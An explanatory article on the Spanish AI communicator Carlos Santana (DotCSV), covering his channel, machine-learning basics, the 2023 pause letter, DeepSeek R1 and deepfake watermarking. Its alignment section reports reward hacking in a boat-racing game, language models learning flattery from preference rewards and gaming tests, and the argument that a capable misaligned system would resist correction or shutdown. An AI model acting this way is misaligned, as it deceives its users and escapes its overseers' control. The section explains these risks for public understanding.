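# Carlos Santana Vega (DotCSV) on artificial general intelligence and AI risk

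## The DotCSV channel and its account of AI, 2017 to 2022

Carlos Santana Vega (born 1992) is a Spanish science communicator from Gran Canaria who explains artificial intelligence (AI) on DotCSV, a YouTube channel he opened in 2017. He took a double degree in computer engineering and business administration at the University of Las Palmas and then a master's in data science at the University of Helsinki, according to *Carlos Santana*, Górriz's (2026) interview for the newspaper Castellón Plaza. He also teaches, but people know him mainly for the channel. Its profile still includes his original promise to help viewers understand how "the next industrial revolution" works.

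The name DotCSV is a pun on Carlos Santana Vega's initials and .csv, the extension of a type of file in which data analysts often keep tables. In May 2022 he explained the name and the channel's origin to Jot Down Kids, a Spanish magazine for young readers. He had wanted for some time to find an entertaining way to explain AI to anybody, but could not make up his mind to start and dropped the idea. He returned to it in the summer of 2017 because the field was booming and more and more people wanted to learn about it.

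According to Górriz, the channel had more than 900,000 followers by October 2026. *Comunicadores de ciencia en diferentes plataformas* (2024), a Universitat Jaume I list of science communicators, gives an earlier, undated count of 636,000 YouTube subscribers, which made DotCSV the tenth largest of 46 channels. The physics channel QuantumFracture had about three million on the same list. Santana's following was much smaller on other platforms, with roughly 88,000 on Twitter, 43,000 on Instagram and 32,000 on the streaming site Twitch.

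Subscriber numbers are a poor measure of influence, and the other evidence is patchy. Picuino's *Artificial intelligence*, a web page of learning material, has a section for DotCSV's videos, near the TED talks and the science channel Veritasium. The videos may therefore be used in teaching, but one page isn't enough to show how widely. Santana also spoke to more than 300 students and professionals at the University of Murcia, according to *Carlos Santana (DotCSV) explica en la Universidad de Murcia las claves* (2026), a report on the news site Murcia.com.

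*Evolución de la divulgación científica* (Valderrama-Santomé, Martínez and Rodríguez-Martelo, 2026) includes a table of six leading Spanish science communicators and projects, selected for visibility, regularity and variety of formats, but omits Santana. Audience size doesn't explain the omission. One of the six, Rocío Vidal's channel La Gata de Schrödinger, has 942,000 followers, about as many as DotCSV, while another, the microbiologist Ignacio López-Goñi, has only a playlist of 22 videos on YouTube. Perhaps the researchers considered AI technology rather than science.

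In *Seguridad de la IA en español*, iaS, a Spanish group that trains people to work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, complains that the debate on AI safety takes place in English although more than 650 million people speak Spanish. iaS counts 17 sessions since February 2026 and a little over 1,000 sign-ups, so DotCSV's following is some 900 times larger. The size of that following doesn't really refute the complaint, because subscribing to a channel about AI in general is not taking part in a debate about safety, and a YouTuber can't change much of what iaS objects to. The leading laboratories are mainly in the United States, Britain and China, and their safety tests are in English even though models behave differently from one language to another. DotCSV's following does show that a large Spanish-speaking public wants to hear about AI. How much of the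 safety debate has reached that public through Santana depends on what he has told it, and he began with the basics.

### Rules, examples and derivatives

Santana uses "artificial intelligence" as an umbrella term for a machine's ability to do anything people would call intelligent. Machine learning is the part of it in which a computer finds the rule for a task from examples, instead of a person writing the rule. He gave Górriz the example of face recognition. Programmers used to work out the logic by which we recognise a face and code it, whereas with machine learning the computer uses data to find the patterns that make something a face.

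A hand-written rule for detecting faces might look for two dark patches side by side with a mouth-shaped line beneath them. It fails on a face in profile, then on sunglasses, then on a scarf, and the programmer has to add an exception each time. A learning program instead starts with thousands of pictures that people have labelled "face" or "no face", and adjusts its internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels. This removes the need to define a face, but nobody can simply read the finished rule, and it can pick up any regularity in the examples, including unwanted ones.

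Deep learning is machine learning with artificial neural networks of many layers, where each layer does a simple calculation on the results of the one before. Santana warned the readers of Jot Down Kids not to take the word "neural" too literally. The designers of these networks took inspiration from the brain as aircraft designers did from birds, but the networks work quite differently from the brain. In his account of the field's history, he gave most of the credit to the researcher Fei-Fei Li. In the early 2010s neither universities nor companies cared much about AI. Li's team assembled an enormous collection of images and ran a competition to classify them (this was ImageNet, though he did not name it). A team with a neural network won by a wide margin, and interest in AI returned at once. By 2026 he thought the term "machine learning" already sounded archaic, and that people who talk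 about the AI revolution mostly mean deep learning.

A network uses derivatives to adjust its numbers in the right direction. The derivative, a favourite of Santana's from school mathematics, measures how much one quantity changes when you nudge another that it depends on. He knows pupils wonder why they have to learn it when they could be playing Minecraft, and he thinks teachers who never say what it is for have failed them. In his example for Jot Down Kids, you could use a derivative to work out how much your final mark would go up if you studied maths for one more hour a day.

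Training a network applies the same idea to the network's mistakes. Take a model so small that it has a single adjustable number, w, and predicts a pupil's mark by multiplying w by the daily hours of study. (The study hours are Santana's example; the figures here are invented.) One pupil studied 2 hours and got a 6. The model starts with w = 1 and so predicts 2, which is 4 too low. Squaring the miss gives an error of 16. The derivative of that error with respect to w is

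2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16,

and the minus sign means that raising w will lower the error. The program therefore moves w in the opposite direction to the derivative, by a small fraction of its size, say 0.05. The new w is 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8. The prediction rises to 3.6 and the error drops to 5.76. A second step takes w to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07, and further steps creep towards w = 3, where the prediction is exactly right.

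If the fraction is too large, a step can increase the error. With 0.3 instead of 0.05, the first step would move w to 5.8, the model would predict an impossible mark of 11.6, and the error would nearly double, to 31.36. Real networks have millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and the program computes a derivative for each one. The full set of derivatives is called the gradient, and the method is called gradient descent.

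DotCSV has a lesson on gradient descent. Video Highlight's *¿Qué es el Descenso del Gradiente?* reproduces the channel's own description of the video, which presents gradient descent as a key algorithm in AI. According to a machine-made summary on the same page, a weaker source than the video, the lesson uses the analogy of someone on hilly ground who repeatedly feels for the steepest way down and takes a step. This standard analogy also illustrates a difficulty with the method, since the walker can end up in a small hollow and never find the deepest valley.

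### The forger and the policeman

When Jot Down Kids asked how one programs an AI that learns to paint, Santana described generative adversarial networks (GANs), which set two neural networks against each other. To a computer, an image is a grid of pixels and each pixel is a few numbers, so painting the Mona Lisa means producing the right combination of numbers. One network, the generator, produces images, and the other, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Santana compared them to a thief who forges banknotes and a policeman who tries to catch the forgeries. When either gets better, the other has to improve too.

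This training also uses the derivative, a step he left out for young readers. Suppose the discriminator gives a generated picture a 10 per cent chance of being real. The program calculates how a small change to each number inside the generator would affect that score, and shifts each number in the direction that raises it. Then it trains the discriminator on a fresh mixture of real and fake pictures. If training goes well, the fakes become so good that the discriminator can do no better than guess at random.

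The forger analogy is a good one, but a human forger studies genuine banknotes. In the standard design, only the discriminator receives the real pictures, and the generator, which does the painting, improves entirely through the discriminator's scores. Santana spoke as if the generator also learned from famous pictures the way a forger learns from real notes.

He called GANs one of the most powerful tools ever developed for making artificial images. That was a fair summary of the previous few years, but a month earlier OpenAI had announced DALL-E 2, a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Diffusion soon replaced GANs as the usual way to make images.

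### What he told Jot Down Kids in 2022

In the interview, the magazine asked Santana why he expected the next great revolution in language processing. He ended his reply by sending readers back to the third question and asking whether they had noticed that an AI wrote the answer. That answer, on how AI already surrounds us in daily life, is therefore no guide to what Santana thinks. He did not identify any other answer as written by an AI.

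Santana argued that language mattered because people speak, read and deal with each other through it, so a machine that can handle language can take instructions from anyone. He looked forward to editing his videos by telling the program to cut ten seconds or turn up track three, instead of using a mouse. Language was also what had astonished him most in AI. Within about a year, as he remembered it, systems that could hardly string five words together had given way to language models (neural networks trained to predict text, which can then write and answer questions) that wrote paragraph after paragraph in several languages, more eloquently than many people. He had not expected to see that so soon.

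This is somewhat at odds with what he said about the limits of AI. He explained that the systems of the day were very good, but only at very specific tasks. An AI taught to tell dogs from cats will do that well, but it can't tell dragons from dinosaurs. He called a system that does only its own task weak or narrow AI. He contrasted it with the human brain, which in one lifetime learns to speak, to cook and to finish the day's Wordle. He called a machine with that versatility "strong" AI, and described it as a much-desired goal that people were working towards. The usual term today is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the wide range of intellectual tasks that people can do. He gave no date for it and did not say whether he thought it dangerous. In 2023 and 2024 he gave a fuller account of the path to AGI.

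The description of AI as narrow is the most outdated part of the interview. It is still true of a classifier trained only on dogs and cats, but not of the leading systems, which translate, write programs, interpret pictures, operate other software and take on tasks they were not individually trained for. A user can ask such a model whether a drawing shows a dragon or a dinosaur. The description was already becoming inaccurate in 2022, since the language models that had so impressed Santana could translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each task. He had noticed how well they wrote but did not connect this with the versatility he was describing as a distant aim.

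His predictions about language have held up much better. He expected that machines would write text that nobody could tell from a person's, and that software would follow instructions in everyday language. Both are now ordinary. When asked for believable science fiction, he picked the film *Her* and the *Black Mirror* episode "Be Right Back", and correctly predicted that relationships between people and machines would soon grow ever closer.

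Santana thought it quite improbable that we would ever see a conscious AI, though he said he was used to AI surprising him. AI had made spectacular progress in recent years, but in his view not towards consciousness, because intelligence and consciousness are very different things. A system can get better at solving problems without having any subjective experience. He also asked how we could know that a machine was conscious if somebody did build one.

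That last point weakens the rest, because if we have no way of recognising consciousness in a machine, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that the field is getting no nearer to it. The distinction between capability and consciousness still holds. Greater capability does not by itself make a system more conscious, and inferring one from the other requires a theory of consciousness, which Santana did not offer. His "improbable" is best read as a hunch, which is more or less how he presented it.

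Santana's claims about bias were better supported. He asked readers to picture a chest surgeon with twenty years' experience who saves a patient after seven hours in the operating theatre, and he thought most would imagine a man. Machine learning models reproduce the same bias because their training data reflect the society that produced them. Until shortly before he wrote, Google Translate had always turned "he/she's a doctor" into the masculine and "he/she's a nurse" into the feminine. Santana added that such translations help keep the bias alive, because people absorb it when they read them.

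His remedy is less convincing than his diagnosis. He wanted neutral, objective algorithms, free of any outside influence, and tests of how they affect people and society. But by his own account the bias comes from the data, so even a perfectly neutral algorithm will learn it. The fix he went on to praise required outside influence. Google Translate had begun to offer both a masculine and a feminine version of "the doctor" because somebody at Google had overruled the pattern in the data. The tests are the better part of his advice, because they examine what a system does rather than how neutral its design is.

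He then turned to ethics, which he called fundamental to developing AI. He said algorithms should respect people's rights and dignity, and society should attend to the threats of a disruptive technology as well as its opportunities. He cited Spider-Man's line about great power and great responsibility, and said this responsibility requires well-defined ethical frameworks that everyone now working in AI accepts. He did not say who should write them or what should happen to a company that refused.

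The only harm he named in that answer was bias, which he had just been discussing. He did not mention alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend, or any risk to humanity as a whole. The interview was for children and included no questions about either topic, so his silence is weak evidence of what he believed in May 2022. Interviewers began to ask about these topics after OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later.

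## General AI, the call for a pause and alignment, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 Santana made a video of about half an hour called "Pasado, Presente y Futuro de la IA" ("Past, Present and Future of AI"). In it he sorts the recent history of AI into numbered stages and looks ahead to Gemini, the family of models that Google announced that May and released in December. ChatTube's *The Evolution of AI* is a machine-made summary of the video. It is a fair guide to the order of the argument but not to Santana's wording or how sure he was, because such summaries can garble a point and this one contradicts itself once.

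### From one task to many

In Deep Learning 1.0, which began roughly ten years before the video, each network did a single task and needed its own large set of hand-labelled examples. With transfer learning, a programmer could take a network already trained on a large collection, keep most of its numbers, and retrain it on a much smaller set of examples for a new task. This works because the early layers have learned to detect edges and textures, which help in recognising almost anything.

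Deep Learning 2.0 begins with networks that can adapt to many tasks. ChatTube places the rise of pre-training, a long first round of training on general material, between 2018 and 2020, and gives OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as an example. Pre-training relies on self-supervised learning, in which the computer makes its own exercises from unlabelled data. For example, it hides the last word of "Las Palmas is the largest city in Gran Canaria", and the network assigns a probability to every word that might fill the gap. The hidden word is the answer, so nobody has to label the data. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right word. The penalty is 1.61 when p is 0.2 and 0.22 when p is 0.8, and gradient descent reduces it as before. Over billions of sentences, a network can keep lowering the penalty only by learning grammar, facts and several languages,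 which makes it versatile.

A year earlier, Santana had told Jot Down Kids that AI was good only at very specific tasks. If ChatTube describes the video accurately, he had since changed his view considerably, and correctly, and now treated versatility as the defining feature of the current systems.

The summary is inconsistent about whether Deep Learning 2.0 learns from labelled or unlabelled data. One passage describes the data as labelled, which would make 2.0 the same as 1.0, but the rest of the summary and the way GPT-3 works point to unlabelled data. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that ChatTube also puts in this stage, falls somewhere in between, because it learned from pictures with captions that people had written for other purposes.

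The video also covers multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data such as text, images and sound, and training on synthetic data, which earlier models generated. ChatTube describes the latter as a virtuous circle in which better models produce better data, which in turn improves the models. The bad material has to be filtered out, as an automatic test can do for computer code, because a model that keeps training on its own unfiltered output copies its mistakes and gradually loses the rare cases. The idea responded to a real shortage of training data. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, said that such data was becoming scarce and that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was experimenting with synthetic data and video. He also said that simply building larger models brought less and less improvement.

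### Learning without data

According to ChatTube, Deep Learning 3.0 would train AI without data, by reinforcement learning. In this method, a system learns by trial and error and is rewarded for good results. The video's main example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess without using any human games.

AlphaZero starts with a network whose numbers are random. For any chess position, the network gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate, v, of how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program does not simply play the likeliest move. It uses the rules of chess to look ahead along the promising lines, and this search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. In this way the program plays a whole game against itself. Suppose that in some position the network put v at 0.2, and the player whose turn it was went on to lose,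 so that the result, z, was −1. The error is

(z − v)² = (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44,

the same squared miss as in the example of the pupil's mark. Gradient descent lowers v for positions like that one and also shifts the move probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred. The improved network then guides a better search, and the next games are better ones to learn from.

So "without data" is a loose description. AlphaZero used no human games, but it learned chess from about 44 million games it played against itself. It could do this because chess, unlike most of life, has exact rules that let a program work out the position after any move, and an undisputed result at the end.

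World models are meant to make up for the missing rules. ChatTube lists them among the video's topics but doesn't record what Santana said about them. Gu (2026), in slides for a Stanford lecture, defines a world model as the "model" in model-based reinforcement learning, meaning the part of a system that predicts what will happen next, given the present situation and a possible action. AlphaZero could use the rules of chess to make these predictions. A kitchen robot has to learn from experience that a cup pushed past the edge of the table will fall, but once it has a decent world model, it can try out movements in the model first and break fewer cups. However, errors accumulate. If each predicted step is right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that a hundred steps in a row are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

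The video also describes robots that learn skills in a simulation and carry them over to the real world, with a language model that takes instructions in ordinary language and plans the actions. The pairing makes sense because a robot that starts from nothing might need millions of random arm movements to discover that cups go in the cupboard, whereas a language model has already learned that from text.

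### What Gemini turned out to be

ChatTube says that Gemini could be the transition to Deep Learning 3.0 and could challenge OpenAI's models. It cites Gemini's expected language abilities and multimodality, and DeepMind's standing as a major developer. Those reasons alone would only support calling Gemini a better 2.0 model. The missing reason is probably DeepMind's record in reinforcement learning, since its head, Demis Hassabis, had said publicly that Gemini would combine language models with techniques from AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor.

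The video ends with AI apparently heading towards AGI. The summary contains no explicit link between the earlier stages and AGI, but their order suggests one. Networks went from one task to many, then to many kinds of data, and a system that also learned by acting could discover things that no human example contains.

The Gemini that Google released in December 2023 was still a Deep Learning 2.0 model. It handled text, images, sound and video, and had learned mainly by predicting existing data. Nine months later, OpenAI became the first to turn to reinforcement learning, using it to train o1 to reason through a problem before answering. Google later did the same with Gemini, and in July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that a version with a reasoning mode called Deep Think had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The company now describes the mode as suited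 to mathematical proofs, new algorithms and research problems in physics and chemistry, so the video's suggestion that AI might produce new mathematics seems well founded.

World models have advanced too. According to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, Genie 3 turns a text prompt into an interactive world that runs at 24 frames a second and stays consistent for minutes. One minute is 1,440 frames, so its errors must build up far more slowly than in the 99 per cent example.

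The forecast was therefore right about the direction but early about Gemini. It was least accurate about training without data, because current systems add reinforcement learning to a model already trained on an enormous amount of human text. Hassabis has a similar view. In an interview summarised in Toby's Guide's *Demis Hassabis* (2026), he explained how ideas from AlphaGo were returning in today's models and estimated that AGI would arrive around 2030. He said the problems still to solve were long-term reasoning, memory and continual learning (continuing to learn after training ends).

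No date for AGI given by Santana in 2023 or 2024 has been found, and ChatTube records none. In 2026 he told Górriz that people are rather limited at predicting the future, though good at adapting to it. In the same answer, however, he extrapolated from recent progress and concluded that the world was going to change enormously, which makes the difficulty of prediction a weaker reason for not naming a year.

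### The six-month pause

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future), published an open letter to AI laboratories. According to Reuters' *Elon Musk y otros piden una pausa en la inteligencia artificial*, the letter asked for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. It asked the laboratories to use the time to establish safety protocols.

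The letter justified the pause by saying that the laboratories were in an out-of-control race to build ever more powerful systems. It said such systems should be developed only once their makers could be confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. El Cronista, an Argentine business newspaper, contrasted this with the institute's 2015 letter, which was mostly optimistic and said that ending disease and poverty was not unthinkable.

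More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the time Reuters reported on it. El Mercurio de Antofagasta (2023) reported over 5,500 signatories in early April, and *What Exactly Are the Dangers Posed by A.I.?* (Carmona, 2023) reported more than 27,000 by May. The best-known AI researchers who signed were Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Two prominent Spanish signatories were Carles Sierra, director of the AI institute of Spain's national research council, and Ulises Cortés of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center.

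The main objection in Spain was that the letter drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing. Nuria Oliver, who directs the research institute ELLIS Alicante, made this case in El País in *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence* (Oliver, 2023). She listed violations of privacy, badly paid data labellers, discrimination, invented content and the concentration of power in a few companies. She traced the letter's priorities to longtermism, the view that protecting the very long-run future should be a leading moral concern, and argued that this view can justify neglecting people who are poor today. She also objected that nobody outside OpenAI knew enough about GPT-4 to say what counted as "more powerful", and that six months was far too short to set up a system of governance when Europe had already spent more than two years on its AI law.

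Oliver's practical complaints are good ones, but her main charge is only partly fair. The letter included the question of whether machines should be allowed to flood our information channels with propaganda and falsehood, which was a near-term risk in 2023. In *Cómo regular el auge de la IA*, a report for El Mundo, Terrasa (2023) shows that Cortés had much the same worries as Oliver but still signed the letter. He expected the quality of truth to fall quickly and democracy to suffer, and he compared the release of AI tools to leaving a thousand uncertified cars around Madrid for anyone to drive without a licence. Oliver could have criticised the proposed pause more strongly, since a halt to training future models does nothing about discrimination or invented facts in the models people already use.

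Others Terrasa interviewed had different objections. José Ignacio Latorre, who wrote a book on ethics for machines, shared the concern but wanted to speed up legislation instead of slowing down science. The Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh thought people would find ways around a moratorium. He didn't believe AI would become superintelligent, and worried instead about the public losing control to big technology companies. Óscar Cordón, an AI professor in Granada, said that worrying about superintelligence was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and suspected that some of the companies behind the letter were simply losing the race. His comparison has aged badly. Hassabis now expects AGI in about four years, although AGI is not the same as superintelligence.

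Santana's position on all this is unknown. Terrasa does not quote him, and no other statement by him about the letter has been found. None of the leading laboratories paused.

### Alignment, and the trouble with rewards

Santana also has no documented explanation of alignment, interpretability or existential risk. That is a pity, because reinforcement learning, which he did explain, is a very good introduction to the subject.

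The result of a chess game is undisputed, so AlphaZero's reward could hardly be wrong. For most tasks, someone has to invent the reward, and the system will pursue what that person wrote down, which may not be what they wanted. Terrasa retells Russell's comparison with the genie in the lamp, who grants exactly what you ask for, so the third wish is always to undo the first two.

This happened in 2016, when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a program to play a boat-racing video game. A person would understand that the goal was to finish the race, but the score came from hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same few targets as they reappeared. Its boat crashed into others, caught fire and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. The program had correctly learned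 to raise its score. The problem is subtler with language models, because there is no game score for a good answer. Developers commonly pay people to compare pairs of answers, train a second network to predict which answer people will prefer, and use its prediction as the reward. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so models learn to flatter.

Looking inside the network might help catch such problems. Guillermo Simari, an Argentine AI professor, complained to Terrasa that there was no scientific knowledge of how these systems behave. Interpretability research tries to provide some by studying what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. In May 2024 Anthropic found a pattern of activity for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models. When the researchers amplified the pattern, the model's answers began to identify it as the bridge. This was good evidence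 that they had interpreted the pattern correctly, but it was one pattern among millions, and researchers were still far from being able to determine a model's goals this way.

The argument for existential risk combines these difficulties with the prospect of a system far more capable than people. If such a system's goal differs from what people intended, it has a reason to prevent them from correcting it, because it is less likely to reach the goal if somebody switches it off or changes it. On this view, a mistake that is funny in a boat race could be irreversible in such a system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, thought the pause letter far too weak for this reason. Terrasa reports that he wanted to shut everything down and expected a sufficiently powerful AI, built under present conditions, to kill everyone.

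Coeckelbergh rejects the first step of the argument because he doesn't expect superintelligence. Someone could also accept that step and hope that methods of control will improve as fast as the systems do. The boat race shows that badly chosen rewards produce unwanted behaviour, but much of the disagreement about existential risk is over whether developers will notice such behaviour in time, which the example doesn't settle.

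### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" (Robison, *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*, 2023). It made the technology chief, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Three days later Meyer wrote in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (2023) that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman now worked for Microsoft. By 22 November, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, Altman was chief executive again.

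The board had explained so little about Altman's dismissal that people speculated about the reasons. El Litoral, a regional newspaper in Argentina, reported a suspicion that the AI itself was involved. It later emerged that senior people at OpenAI had warned the board about Altman's conduct. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not told it he owned the company's start-up fund. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concern about the safety of OpenAI's products.

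No live stream or comment by Santana about the crisis has been found, so it is unclear how well he judged it. The format of his streams is also undocumented. According to ChatTube's summary of the Gemini video, he had already announced a second YouTube channel, where he would try out new AI tools and post updates more often. The crisis shows why he might want one for fast-moving news. Unlike a lesson on reinforcement learning, which stays useful for years, a carefully edited video about Altman's new job at Microsoft would have been out of date within two days. AI in Context, a YouTube channel that makes videos for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, avoided this problem by waiting until much more was known before telling the story of Altman's dismissal and return.

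## Progress, open models, deepfakes and the EU AI Act, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in several countries, although OpenAI had offered a similar model, o1, since September 2024. *DeepSeek se adelanta a ChatGPT con su modelo razonador*, an explainer from the Ecuadorian news site Primicias, draws on a video in which Santana said that such models, like people, take more time over an answer. He said DeepSeek succeeded partly because it had "sold" the merits of its model better than OpenAI had.

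That is a reasonable explanation of the downloads, though "sold" understates the difference between the two products. OpenAI charged for o1 and told users how long the model had spent reasoning, while DeepSeek gave R1 away and showed the reasoning, including expressions of doubt, as the model produced it. Salesmanship doesn't explain why Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, lost about 17 per cent of its market value in a day. Investors feared that good models would need far fewer chips, because DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run of R1's base model at under $6 million, a figure that excluded salaries and earlier experiments.

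### Answers a computer can check

R1 is also a good example of the reinforcement learning that Santana had expected to drive the next stage of AI. DeepSeek first made R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to copy. According to *Por qué Deepseek está despertando a gigantes de la IA como OpenAI*, a blog post by the software company Zilliz, R1-Zero reasoned well but repeated itself and mixed languages. DeepSeek made R1's answers clearer by training it on prepared examples before the reinforcement learning.

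The reward came largely from questions with checkable answers. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 30. The model writes eight solutions, and a short program compares the last line of each with the correct answer, 10. Two are right and get a reward of 1, and six are wrong and get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are, is 0.43. DeepSeek's method scores each solution by how far it beat the average:

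(reward − average) ÷ standard deviation.

A right solution scores (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about 1.7, and a wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes every step of the right solutions a little more likely and every step of the wrong ones a little less likely. Nobody has to identify the good steps. Over many thousands of questions, habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as rechecking a calculation, become more common.

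If all eight solutions are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. So the developer needs many problems that the model solves some of the time and a checker that uses little enough compute to run millions of times, both of which are available in mathematics and programming.

Plenty of work has neither, and this was one of the subjects of Santana's guest appearance on Sintonía, a podcast from the Andalusian AI research institute DaSCI. DaSCI's *Episode 51* (2025), the programme's description of the conversation, calls "unverifiable problems" the next big challenge for AI and gives software architecture and creative writing as examples. No recording or transcript has turned up, so Santana's position on this, or on anything else in the description, is unknown.

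The argument is good, whoever made it. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests. But a large program with bad architecture, meaning that its parts fit together poorly, may pass every test and then make each change slow and risky for years. By the time anyone knows, it is far too late to use the result as a reward. Short stories never get a settled verdict, because good readers disagree about them.

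For tasks without checkable answers, developers can train a network to predict what people will prefer, though this risks encouraging flattery. They can also break a vague judgement into a checklist (does the story keep to one narrator, does the ending follow from the beginning?), but a dull story can meet every criterion. Using a second model as judge is inexpensive, but if it has the same preferences as the model it grades, the reward will reinforce their shared weaknesses. Checkable tasks are not entirely safe either, because a model can learn to write code that recognises the tests and passes them without doing the job.

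R1-Zero's faults fit the argument. Its reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was right, and the model became good at answering correctly. The reward didn't measure how readable its reasoning was, and the reasoning was repetitive and mixed languages. However, one model isn't enough evidence of how fast AI in general improves at each kind of work, and a round of training on prepared examples was enough to make R1 clearer.

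### Predicting badly, adapting well

DaSCI's description also mentions the possibility of an "AI winter", a period in which disappointment sharply reduces funding and interest, as happened in the 1970s and again around 1990. No winter came in the following year. When Santana lectured at the University of Murcia on 12 November 2026, his title was still "The future of AI: beyond the hype". According to the university's account, which Murcia.com published as *Carlos Santana (DotCSV) explica en la Universidad de Murcia las claves*, he urged the audience to separate current promises from the technology's real potential. He also discussed the systems that generate images, video, music and text, and said that AI is now everywhere. The account doesn't include an example of a promise he thinks is empty.

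His interview with Górriz a month earlier is more informative because the answers are in his own words. He expanded on his remark that people predict badly but adapt well, saying that they turn novelty into routine so fast that they hardly notice how AI is developing or where it is taking them.

If progress compounds, people can easily underestimate it. Someone who sees a quantity double in a year and expects the same increase every year will predict six times the starting level after five years. If it keeps doubling, it will reach 32 times that level. The mistake is easier to make once people get used to this year's level and forget how recently it was impossible. But growth can also stall, for example when developers run out of problems whose solutions they can check.

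The half about adapting needs a qualification too. People adapt well when a change is slow enough to learn from and mistakes can be corrected. They got used to chatbots in about a year. Some kinds of adapting have drawbacks, and DaSCI's description includes the question of which abilities AI will cause to atrophy. A translator who now only corrects a machine's drafts has adapted, but may eventually be less able to spot the machine's errors. People can't adapt to a disaster that leaves nobody able to learn from it, which is what those who worry about existential risk have in mind. Santana was answering a general question about how humanity is handling AI, so it would be unfair to read his remark as a reply to them.

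He gives no date for AGI in any statement found from 2025 or 2026. He predicts that the world will change enormously, which is too vague to be proved wrong. The forecast in Górriz's headline, that AI will make technology much friendlier and more accessible, is more specific. It continues Santana's hope in 2022 of editing his videos by telling the program what to do, and it is already coming true. But friendlier technology isn't necessarily more reliable, and errors are harder to notice when the answer is in fluent, plain Spanish.

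### Open models and deepfakes

Tools that are easier to use also make forgery easier. A deepfake is an AI-made image, video or sound that passes for a recording of something real. DaSCI's description includes the question of whether detecting deepfakes will be a lost battle against open-source models. R1 is more exactly an open-weight model, though it is often called open source, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters. DeepSeek published it under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but did not publish the training data, so others can modify R1 but not rebuild it from scratch.

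Santana's only comment on record about an open-weight model concerns how DeepSeek sold R1, not its openness. Representatives of the Spanish government presented its Open Source Artificial Intelligence Community at the Murcia event, where he was also on the programme, but that doesn't show whether he agrees with them. The case for open weights is strong. A hospital can run such a model without sending patients' records to another company, researchers can study how it works internally, and nobody can withdraw it or raise its price. Deepfakes are part of the case against, because the people who make them can use the models just as freely.

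One way to identify AI-made images is a watermark, a hidden pattern that the generator adds. In a simple version, the generator uses a secret key to choose 100,000 pairs of pixels scattered over the picture. It makes the first pixel of each pair one level brighter and the second one level darker, on a scale of 256 levels, which nobody can see. In an unmarked picture the differences between the two pixels more or less cancel out, so their average is close to zero. If a typical difference is about 100 levels, chance will move the average by only around

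100 ÷ √100,000 ≈ 0.32.

The watermark moves it by 2, more than six times as much, so anyone with the key can recognise the picture with near certainty. Commercial watermarks such as Google's SynthID use neural networks to embed a pattern that can survive cropping and compression.

When the model runs on a company's servers, users can't skip the watermarking step, though they can try to damage the watermark afterwards. When the model runs on a user's own computer, the user controls the code. The first public version of the image generator Stable Diffusion came with a program that added an invisible watermark, and users could turn it off by deleting a line or so. Developers can instead train a model so that the watermark is built into its parameters, but a determined user can train it out again. The user of an open model also has no account that a company could close, and no company keeps a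 log of what the model made.

Without a watermark, a detector has to look for the traces that generators leave by accident, such as odd textures or shadows. A forger with an open model can keep generating pictures until some get past a published detector, or train the model to fool it, as in Santana's analogy of the forger and the policeman. Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose one picture in a hundred is fake, and the detector catches 95 per cent of the fakes but also flags 5 per cent of the real pictures. Out of 10,000 pictures, it will flag 95 fakes and 495 real ones, so only about 16 per cent of its alarms will be correct.

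People can probably no longer recognise every fake by looking at it, but it is still possible to prove that a genuine recording is genuine. Provenance records such as Content Credentials, a standard that several camera makers and software companies support, are designed to do this. The camera calculates a short code from the contents of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changes the picture, the code no longer matches the file. Editing programs can add their own signed entries, so a newspaper's readers can see, for example, that the picture editor only cropped the photograph.

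An open model doesn't help a forger here, because the hard part is getting the newspaper's key, not making a convincing picture. But provenance records have other weaknesses. Screenshots and many uploads to social networks remove them, and a missing record proves nothing as long as most genuine pictures have none. A camera will also sign a real photograph of a screen that is showing a fake. The records will help a news agency or a court a lot. They won't do much for someone who gets a frightening voice message that sounds like their daughter, and that person should hang up and call her.

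### Is the AI Act obsolete?

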